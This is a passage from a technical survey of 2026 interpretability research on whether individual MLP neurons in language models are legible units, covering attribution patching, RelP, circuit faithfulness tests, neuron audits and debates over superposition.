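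The errors are partly predictable. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt the errors for many units have the same sign. They actually patch 256 neurons per layer, some chosen as a representative sample and the others for their large estimates, and shift every remaining estimate by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same running time to verify the largest estimates. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which also accounts for how the slope changes. For $v^2$, such a correction recovers the 8 exactly.

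### Freezing parts of the backward pass

Nanda found that attribution patching worked well for small parts of GPT-2 Small, such as the output of one attention head, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. A large swap moves the activations far from the point where the gradient was computed, and layer normalization makes the model's response especially nonlinear.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. The method, relevance patching, leaves the forward pass unchanged and treats some quantities as constants on the backward pass, including the divisor in layer normalization and the attention weights, as in the input heatmaps of Ali and colleagues. The activation functions GELU and SiLU multiply a number by a gate that depends on that number, and RelP holds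 this gate constant too. Where the network multiplies two signals together, each receives half of the usual gradient.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. RelP is about as fast as attribution patching, but it requires choosing suitable rules for each architecture.

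The rules do not improve every estimate, as $v^2$ shows if one treats it as the product of $v$ with itself:

| Change in $v$ | True change in $v^2$ | Gradient | Half the gradient, as in RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 0 | −9 | −18 | −9 |
| From 3 to 1 | −8 | −12 | −6 |
| From 1 to 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Halving gives the right answer when the swap removes $v$ entirely, but it is less accurate than the gradient when $v$ rises from 1 to 3. The evidence for RelP is therefore its measured agreement with real patching, though that agreement may not hold for other models and units.

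### Where earlier studies read their neurons

Researchers often want to find a circuit, a small set of units that together account for a behaviour. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that attribution patching identified circuits better than earlier automated methods based on activation patching. But Zhang and colleagues point out that accurate estimates for single units do not guarantee a good circuit, because units can interact. Researchers therefore have to test the whole set together.

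Marks and colleagues did so for subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, a model should prefer "have" to "has". They kept the highest-scoring units and set all the others to their average activations, a procedure called mean ablation. If $m(C)$ is the metric with only circuit $C$ intact, $m(M)$ its value for the full model and $m(\emptyset)$ its value with every unit ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is

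$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Completeness is the same fraction as faithfulness, but computed for the units outside the circuit. It should be close to 0, because removing a complete circuit should destroy the behaviour. Suppose the full model scores the right verb 4 logits above the wrong one, and the fully ablated model scores them equally. If the circuit alone produces a gap of 3.6 logits, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit still produces a gap of 0.4, completeness is 0.1.

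In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 SAE features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. This appeared to be strong evidence against using neurons as the unit of analysis. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues later found much the same gap using RelP, so better attribution scores alone did not close it.

Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of a hidden vector, even one that no nonlinear function had produced. Their features came from SAEs trained on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and they compared these features with the coordinates of the same vectors. An MLP layer's neurons come earlier, before the down-projection (the layer's second weight matrix) turns their activations into the layer's output.

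Each neuron writes to many output coordinates at once. If only one neuron is active and it adds (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to the residual stream, a circuit made of neurons can preserve this contribution with a single unit, but a circuit made of output coordinates needs all four. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output has 4,096 coordinates.

### Agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B and compared the two places to read neurons. They used four kinds of sentence, ranging from those with simple subjects, such as "The parents", to those with a relative clause after the subject, such as "The athlete that the managers like". For each kind, they scored the units on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the circuits on 40 others. The metric was the difference between the logits of the right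 and wrong verb forms.

Arora and colleagues found that, with integrated gradients as the scoring method, circuits of neurons read before the down-projection were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates that performed similarly. The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP closed the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues used the attribution scores only to choose the neurons, and measured faithfulness and completeness by ablating units in the original model.

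The distribution of scores helps explain the difference. Scores for neurons before the down-projection varied more and included more extreme values, so a few top neurons could account for more of the effect. The top neurons were also spread fairly evenly across the model's layers, while the top MLP output coordinates were concentrated in the last two. Arora and colleagues attribute the advantage to the neurons' privileged basis, which the outputs lack.

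The main result also held when they scored neurons without a contrasting prompt, using zero as the baseline, and when they ablated units to zero instead of to their averages. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, circuits made of neurons were again much smaller than those made of output coordinates, and neurons performed similarly to SAE features. The comparison may even slightly favour the SAEs, because Arora and colleagues counted an SAE's reconstruction error as a single unit in the circuit. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that such an error is a whole vector and cannot fairly be compared with a neuron.

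The whole mechanism is larger than these two hundred neurons, though. The test ablates only the kind of unit under study, so the attention layers keep running while most neurons are fixed at their average values. The count also leaves out the connections between neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 of these connections to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness.

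RelP's advantage also seems to depend on the size of the units. On a benchmark for finding circuits of whole attention heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1, RelP and attribution patching applied to connections both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random circuits.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Agreement is a simple task, so Arora and colleagues also examined two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had traced these steps in one of their own models using cross-layer transcoders, networks trained to reproduce the output of MLP layers with sparse features. Arora and colleagues used 50 such questions to look for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

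For the Dallas question, the researchers excluded 12 neurons by hand and kept those whose score was at least 0.5 per cent of the sum of the five highest logits, which left 257. From these they chose 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These correspond to the groups in the earlier study, but the researchers already knew those groups when they chose the 23 neurons, which makes the match less striking.

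Changing the activations is a better test. Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top prediction in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the "state" group's activations did not change the top prediction, so only the descriptions support that group's label.

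They also tested the highest-scoring "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions. Its description is the word "is" when referring to state capitals. In most cases, adjusting this neuron alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. This supports premise N3, that a neuron's concept also describes what it contributes to the output, at least for this neuron on these questions.

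### How much of the case against neurons remains

Part of the case against neurons rested on where researchers read them and how they scored them. In Llama, reading them before the down-projection made the larger difference, and RelP accounted for the rest. The figure of 1,500 neurons for half of a behaviour therefore does not show that circuits of true MLP neurons must be large. It also comes from a much smaller model, so it is not directly comparable to the 200 neurons in Llama.

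Other evidence is unaffected because the blind ratings by Bricken and colleagues already compared features with true MLP neurons, and the polysemantic early-layer neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined were true neurons too. Arora and colleagues' own circuits contain neurons that are hard to reconcile with premise N1, that each neuron stands for one concept. One late neuron in the agreement circuit activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

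A circuit can be small even if its neurons respond to several features. Nanda notes that if each of a neuron's features is rare, a narrow set of prompts will probably contain only one of them. The neuron will then appear to have a single role, even if it does something different on other texts. Finding a circuit of 200 neurons for agreement thus shows that few neurons matter for the task, but not how many other tasks they serve.

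Arora and colleagues say that even the small circuits, if reasonably comprehensive, have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They say researchers need better descriptions and principled ways to group neurons. They also recommend comparing any new kind of learned dictionary with MLP neurons, which recent work on circuits had not done.

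## The 2026 case for returning to neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons because they had misread the evidence, some of which he had helped to publish. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 explained the neurons of GPT-2. Earlier in 2026, Arora and colleagues had shown that circuits of neurons can be nearly as small as circuits of SAE features. Cammarata's broader claim, which he calls a working hypothesis, is that most neurons in modern networks have an intelligible function, so researchers can study them without first training a second network to untangle them.

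His argument has four steps:

1. The example that introduced superposition in a real network was a misreading.
2. The late neurons of InceptionV1 were illegible because of flaws in its architecture, and they become legible once someone fixes those flaws.
3. Neurons that seem to mix unrelated things have mostly grown from one concept into neighbouring ones.
4. Most neurons in current language models are understandable too, as an audit of one such model suggests.

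### The car among the dog neurons

*Zoom In* described a car feature that seemed to spread over several dog neurons. The researchers assumed that later neurons could recover the feature by combining the dog neurons in the right proportions. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he attributes the pattern to ordinary generalization and composition.

It matters whether later neurons use the combination. Suppose a car adds 0.5 to the activation of each of four dog neurons. To detect cars from this, a later neuron would need positive weights from all four, so that it responded when they rose together. If no such neuron exists, the network has not stored the car there in any useful sense, even though a researcher could find a trace of it.

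Cammarata adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example. The correction removes the best-known case from image networks but leaves the evidence from language models, such as the three neurons Gurnee and colleagues had to combine to identify "social security".

### A legible version of InceptionV1

The last layer of InceptionV1 was another reason for pessimism, because the people who first studied it could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata blames design problems that made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made the neurons look even less coherent. He retrained the network with architectural changes that researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons in the new version are easy to interpret.

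The result is impressive because he changed neither the model's size nor its training data. If the neurons had been mixing concepts for lack of room, a network of the same size trained on the same pictures should have mixed them too. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that neurons in smaller networks will mix more unrelated concepts. But in his small networks, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars.

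The percentage still depends on what counts as easy to interpret, and a neuron can fit a broad label like "cars" more easily than a narrow one. The SoLU models of Elhage and colleagues are also a reason for caution, because some of the models' features seemed to have moved into small activations, which nobody was examining.

Older image networks provide some contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, neurons give less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the mixtures of neurons along which activations vary most. A layer has no more principal components than neurons, so this finding does not support superposition. But it does mean single neurons are not always the best units of explanation, at least in a network with AlexNet's design.

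### How a neuron acquires several meanings

Cammarata calls his alternative to superposition "recursive generalization". One of his examples is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well call it polysemantic, since "iy" and "do it yourself" have no obvious connection without the intermediate "diy".

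He credits the idea to a little-noticed part of *Multimodal Neurons* (2021), which he co-wrote before he could watch neurons develop over training. He has since retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the hardest neurons to interpret that he could find. He reports that these too were expanding to respond to adjacent features.

The two explanations differ on which concepts come to share a neuron. Under superposition, concepts share a neuron because they rarely interfere, so a researcher can infer almost nothing about one from another, whereas under recursive generalization, each new concept resembles an earlier one. But people can connect almost any two concepts after the fact, for example by going from a cat to cat food, then to a supermarket, then to the cars outside it. A record of the neuron during training is better evidence than a plausible chain, because it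 can show whether the intermediate steps occurred, and in that order.

Theoretical work also suggests that training can favour specialised neurons. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that predict a number from clustered data. Individual neurons aligned with features relevant to one cluster, and a substantial fraction activated mostly on inputs from that cluster. The paper proves that this specialisation lets the networks learn from less data than methods that rely on one low-dimensional representation for all inputs. Real text may not divide into clusters so neatly, though. The result is also weaker than N1, the premise that each neuron stands for one concept, because only a substantial fraction of the neurons responded mostly to one cluster.

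### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's figures for language models count something slightly different from neurons. In models such as Qwen and Llama, the activation of neuron $k$ is the product of two numbers:

$$m_k = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_k \cdot x)\,(u_k \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the input to the MLP layer, and $g_k$ and $u_k$ are learned weight vectors. SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU, so the first factor, the gate, is close to zero when $g_k \cdot x$ is well below zero. The second factor can be positive or negative. If $g_k \cdot x = 3$ and $u_k \cdot x = -2$, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron adds −5.7 times its output vector to the residual stream. Cammarata treats strong positive and strong negative activations as two "poles" of the neuron and judges each pole separately.

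In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

These numbers are much higher than the earlier ones. Bricken and colleagues scored the median neuron in their small transformer 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and Cammarata recalls that his OpenAI project found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the increase to better tools and newer models, but the audits also used different criteria, so the change in the percentages does not measure how much neurons have changed.

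Counting poles also makes the test easier to pass. A neuron that responds to one thing when positive and to something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. The neuron for English "it" and Russian nouns that Arora and colleagues found is roughly of this type. Two features sharing one dimension and pointing in opposite directions are also the simplest form of superposition in the toy models. Counting poles is reasonable for someone who wants to read neurons, because the sign of an activation is easy to see. But 90 per cent of poles can have one job while many neurons have two.

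Cammarata himself cautions that the share of neurons with one job varies with the layer, with how weak an activation one includes, and with what one considers a single thing. In the small samples he examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He regards any such score as rough and included one mainly because early readers wanted a number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) announces a labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure.

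### What counts as one concept

Much of the disagreement comes from how finely people divide concepts. One of Cammarata's example neurons responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who divides concepts finely would count several for each neuron, while Cammarata sees a single function that extends to related things.

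He argues that the exact number of things a neuron responds to matters less than why they share it. If they are related in meaning, a researcher who learns that a neuron responds to the *Titanic* can guess that ships and voyages might activate it too, whereas an arbitrary grouping would give no clue to its other uses. This is a sensible standard for a working tool, but it replaces N1 with the weaker premise that the things a neuron responds to are related.

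The weaker premise needs a control. Raters who see that a neuron responds to ships and steam engines will probably find a connection, so they should also rate pairs of concepts taken from two different neurons. If they called these mixed pairs related nearly as often, their ratings would be weak evidence about the neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a similar control when they mixed random sentences with the top sentences for BERT's coordinates.

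Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by examining what a neuron does in a circuit. For each context, they trace which earlier neurons drive the activation and how later neurons use the output. They then group these small circuits into modes. Two texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the model processes them in the same way.

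In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues state that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and they conclude only that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions.

### Whether weak activations matter

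A neuron that seems easy to interpret from its strongest activations often seems less so from its weaker ones. If the model hardly uses the weaker activations, little is lost by leaving them out of the neuron's label. To test whether the model relies on them, Tigges and colleagues set weak activations to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text.

Their model is a mixture of experts. Each of its MLP layers contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A shared expert also processes every token. In each layer, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron activations in the selected experts and removed the other 92.2 per cent, which raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. For a model with a loss of 2 (in natural logarithms), that rise would typically lower the probability of the correct token by about 6 per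 cent.

This is good evidence that the model depends mainly on strong activations when it predicts ordinary text, but it does not show that each of those activations has only one meaning. A neuron that responded to 100 unrelated features, each present in one token in 10,000, would be active on only about 1 per cent of tokens and would still be highly polysemantic. A small rise in average loss could also hide a large effect on a few rare texts.

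The share also depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. According to inneratom-ai, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the model's active neurons when that expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to stay within the same rise in loss to 12 per cent.

The critique applies this limit of 2.9 per cent to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen of them are dense, meaning that every token uses the whole of each MLP layer. The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four dense families, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Gemma 3. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token rose:

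| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers are much larger than the 200 or so neurons in the agreement circuits of Arora and colleagues. Those circuits had to account only for the choice between two verb forms, whereas the remaining neurons here have to preserve the whole prediction.

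The results are consistent with single neurons being legible, since a larger model could use more neurons that each have one function. But they limit how useful legible neurons are, because even if all 286,000 had perfect labels, no person could read the list for one token. The largest models have far more neurons than Gemma 3.

The router might also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly computer code to one expert, a neuron there will respond mostly to code regardless of what its weights have learned, because it rarely receives anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of the selectivity seems to come from sorting the tokens. The group has not run this check on the model that Tigges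 and colleagues used. In that model, the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed, so the explanation may not apply there.

### What a description predicts

Tigges and colleagues also used AI agents to experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in three ways. In the first test, a judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would activate in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.

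That comparison is quite easy to pass. A neuron's strong activations might be 90 per cent about Colorado and 10 per cent about tornadoes. In a test with equal numbers of activating and random passages, a judge told only about Colorado could reject every random passage, miss every tornado passage, and still be right 95 per cent of the time. Random text also contains few near misses, such as passages about Utah and Wyoming, which are needed to find out whether the neuron represents Colorado or the western United States in general.

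The second test checks the description against the neuron's effect. A model used the description to guess the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers substituted these guesses for the real values. For strong activations, this undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. This is stronger evidence than the detection score, because the guesses have to be good enough for the rest of the network to use. But the test largely leaves out weak activations, so it provides little evidence about them.

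In the third test, the agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Like feature visualization in image networks, this confirms that a description fits a neuron's strongest activations, but it can't rule out a second meaning at other activation levels.

Any of these scores could change with the texts. That is the objection of the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, who points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes testing the method on several kinds of unusual input:

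- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself;
- random words strung together;
- "glitch" tokens, which make models behave strangely;
- system prompts and other documents to which training gives special weight;
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

The post reports no experiments, so it does not show that the descriptions would fail on such texts. But the interpretability illusion in BERT is a good reason to take the objection seriously. The objection applies especially to N2, the premise that a neuron's strongest inputs reveal its concept.

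*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) also argues that, to say a neuron represents a concept, researchers have to choose both a set of inputs and a rule for turning activations into a statement about the neuron. A search for neurons that detect "for" loops in code, for example, should also include ordinary sentences containing the word "for", because otherwise a neuron that merely responds to the word will look like a loop detector. According to the study, samples of natural text don't control for this confound, and hand-made templates rarely include it.

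### Judging a neuron by what it adds

The studies so far start mainly from what activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) starts from the neuron's output, the subject of premise N3. If a neuron's output vector combined two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both whenever it activated, even when only one was relevant.

To read these vectors, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to identify concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here describes how a small change in a middle layer affects later activations. If $\bar{J}_l$ is the average of such tables for layer $l$, and $U$ is the matrix that turns the model's final vector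 into token scores, the reading of a neuron's output vector $v_k$ is roughly

$$U \bar{J}_l\, v_k$$

Geva and colleagues had used $U v_k$ in 2020. The J-lens adds $\bar{J}_l$ to account for the average effect of the layers in between.

Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct activates on two prompts that seem unrelated, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, because the software is called John the Ripper. An automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

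This example shows that the neuron can be interpreted, but it doesn't support N3. The description of the neuron's inputs was wrong about what the neuron contributed, and the neuron made sense only once someone read its output. The example therefore supports a version of N1 in which the output defines the concept, and it gives another reason to doubt labels based on top examples alone.

The figure of 1 per cent also depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that the J-lens relies on an average that weights all token positions equally, including some whose very noisy gradients corrupt the result. They describe an improved version that groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It also uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a heatmap method. The lens still translates everything into tokens, so it can miss an effect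 that no word describes, such as keeping track of a position in a list.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This answers the objection that each layer might use its own code. They usually had to switch off many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

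A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), applies neurons to practical tasks. The researchers chose neurons using the passages that activated them most strongly, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings, with no further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These results show that neurons are useful even if some have more than one meaning, since the researchers could choose the best ones.

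Reading an output vector also assumes that it means the same thing at every strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but steer towards an unrelated one when added together. He built these vectors deliberately, so they may be unlike anything a model learns by itself. But they are a warning for people who label neurons by their outputs and for those who prefer learned features, because the decoders for learned features also assign each feature a direction.

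### Groups of neurons with a shared job

The experiments on facts suggest that the useful unit may often be several neurons working together. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for such groups without deciding in advance what the groups should do. They scored every neuron on each of 10 million prompts by the size of its activation at the last token times the gradient of the top prediction's log probability. They kept the top five neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, and used a clustering program to divide the linked neurons into "communities" of at most 128.

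They then tested the communities on other prompts. To measure how far an intervention changed the model's prediction, they used the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. A community counted as explaining the contribution of one or more layers if it met three conditions:

- Removing the community changed the prediction by at least 0.7.
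- Keeping it and removing the other neurons in those layers changed the prediction by at most 0.2.
- Removing all the neurons in those layers changed the prediction by at least 0.7, so the layers mattered in the first place.

(In the last two tests they always kept a few neurons that are important on a large share of prompts.)

One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Without these neurons, the model completes "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". Removing them changed the prediction by a median of 4.99 on prompts that end in "an". When Shilov and colleagues kept only these six neurons and four that are always important, out of 86,016 in the six layers, the median change was 0.053.

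This community does not depend on any single neuron. Removing any one of its six neurons left the average change at 0.06 to 0.07, about the same as with all six in place, but removing a particular set of three raised it to 2.20. Someone who tested the neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the change from 0.05 to 7.37.

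At least one community explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of prompts. The share was 8.7 per cent for at least four layers and 3.3 per cent for at least twelve. In a smaller experiment that used 1 million prompts for discovery, Shilov and colleagues also tested communities whose neurons had been shuffled within each layer. The shuffled communities explained 2.9 per cent of prompts, compared with 9.9 per cent for the real ones. The method therefore finds real structure, but shuffled communities could account for roughly three in ten of its successes.

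Even a successful search gives only a partial explanation, because the rest of the model keeps running. For about 90 per cent of prompts, the search found no small group of neurons that explained even one layer. Shilov and colleagues point out that this success rate is not an upper limit, since they looked only at the last token of each prompt, put each neuron into one group per run, and needed many examples of a behaviour to discover it. The groups they found mostly have narrow functions. Of those they classified, 42.3 per cent handle common phrases and 19.5 per cent suppress particular tokens.

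The choice between inputs and effects mattered here too. Groups of neurons picked by activation strength, without gradients, explained only 2.5 to 2.7 per cent of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups. The most active neurons are not necessarily the ones that matter for a prediction, even if a neuron has most of its effect when it activates strongly, as Tigges and colleagues found.

### Superposition outside the neurons

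A transformer could have clean neurons and still have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not among the neurons. She limits this claim to well-trained models close to full capacity, because compression is unnecessary in a model with spare capacity.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream is under more pressure to share its dimensions than a single MLP layer is. Each of the model's 32 layers has 14,336 neurons, and all 458,752 write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 neurons per dimension, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other. One MLP layer has 3.5 neurons per dimension of its input.

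Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise from interference, and that the effort of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gains. She also cites VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. This result is suggestive at best, because the number of components a method finds can depend on how the method works, just as the number of SAE features depends on the size of the dictionary.

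Her view requires an explanation of how a model could store more facts than it has neurons. One possibility is that each fact depends on a combination of neurons with broader meanings. A layer of 14,336 neurons has many possible combinations, including more than 100 million pairs. But Gurnee and colleagues called the three neurons for "social security" a case of superposition, so part of the dispute is over what that word means. The substantive question is whether each neuron in a combination makes sense by itself, and the early neurons in that study seemed not to.

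In August 2026, shortly before Cammarata's essay, Turner, Wu and Batson restated the case for learned features in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They described neurons as polysemantic because each contributes to several features, in ways that depend on the context. Learned features appeal to them because a feature's description can hold in every context. The modes that Tigges and colleagues found partly support this view, since a neuron with two modes needs a description of when each applies. The two sides differ on how common such neurons are and whether a short list of modes is good enough.

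Turner and colleagues also identify a problem that better units would not solve. They call a connection between two units an interference weight if it exists only because both use the same crowded residual stream, and it is useless or harmful to the model. Even a perfect set of features or neurons would have such connections. In Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron in the last layer reads from a stream to which about 444,000 earlier neurons can write. The cosine similarity of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has an absolute value of about 0.016, so nearly all of those neurons would have some connection to it by chance. A researcher with a reliable name for every neuron in a transformer would still have to find out which connections the model uses, which Olah and colleagues did not have to do for the dog-head circuit of InceptionV1.
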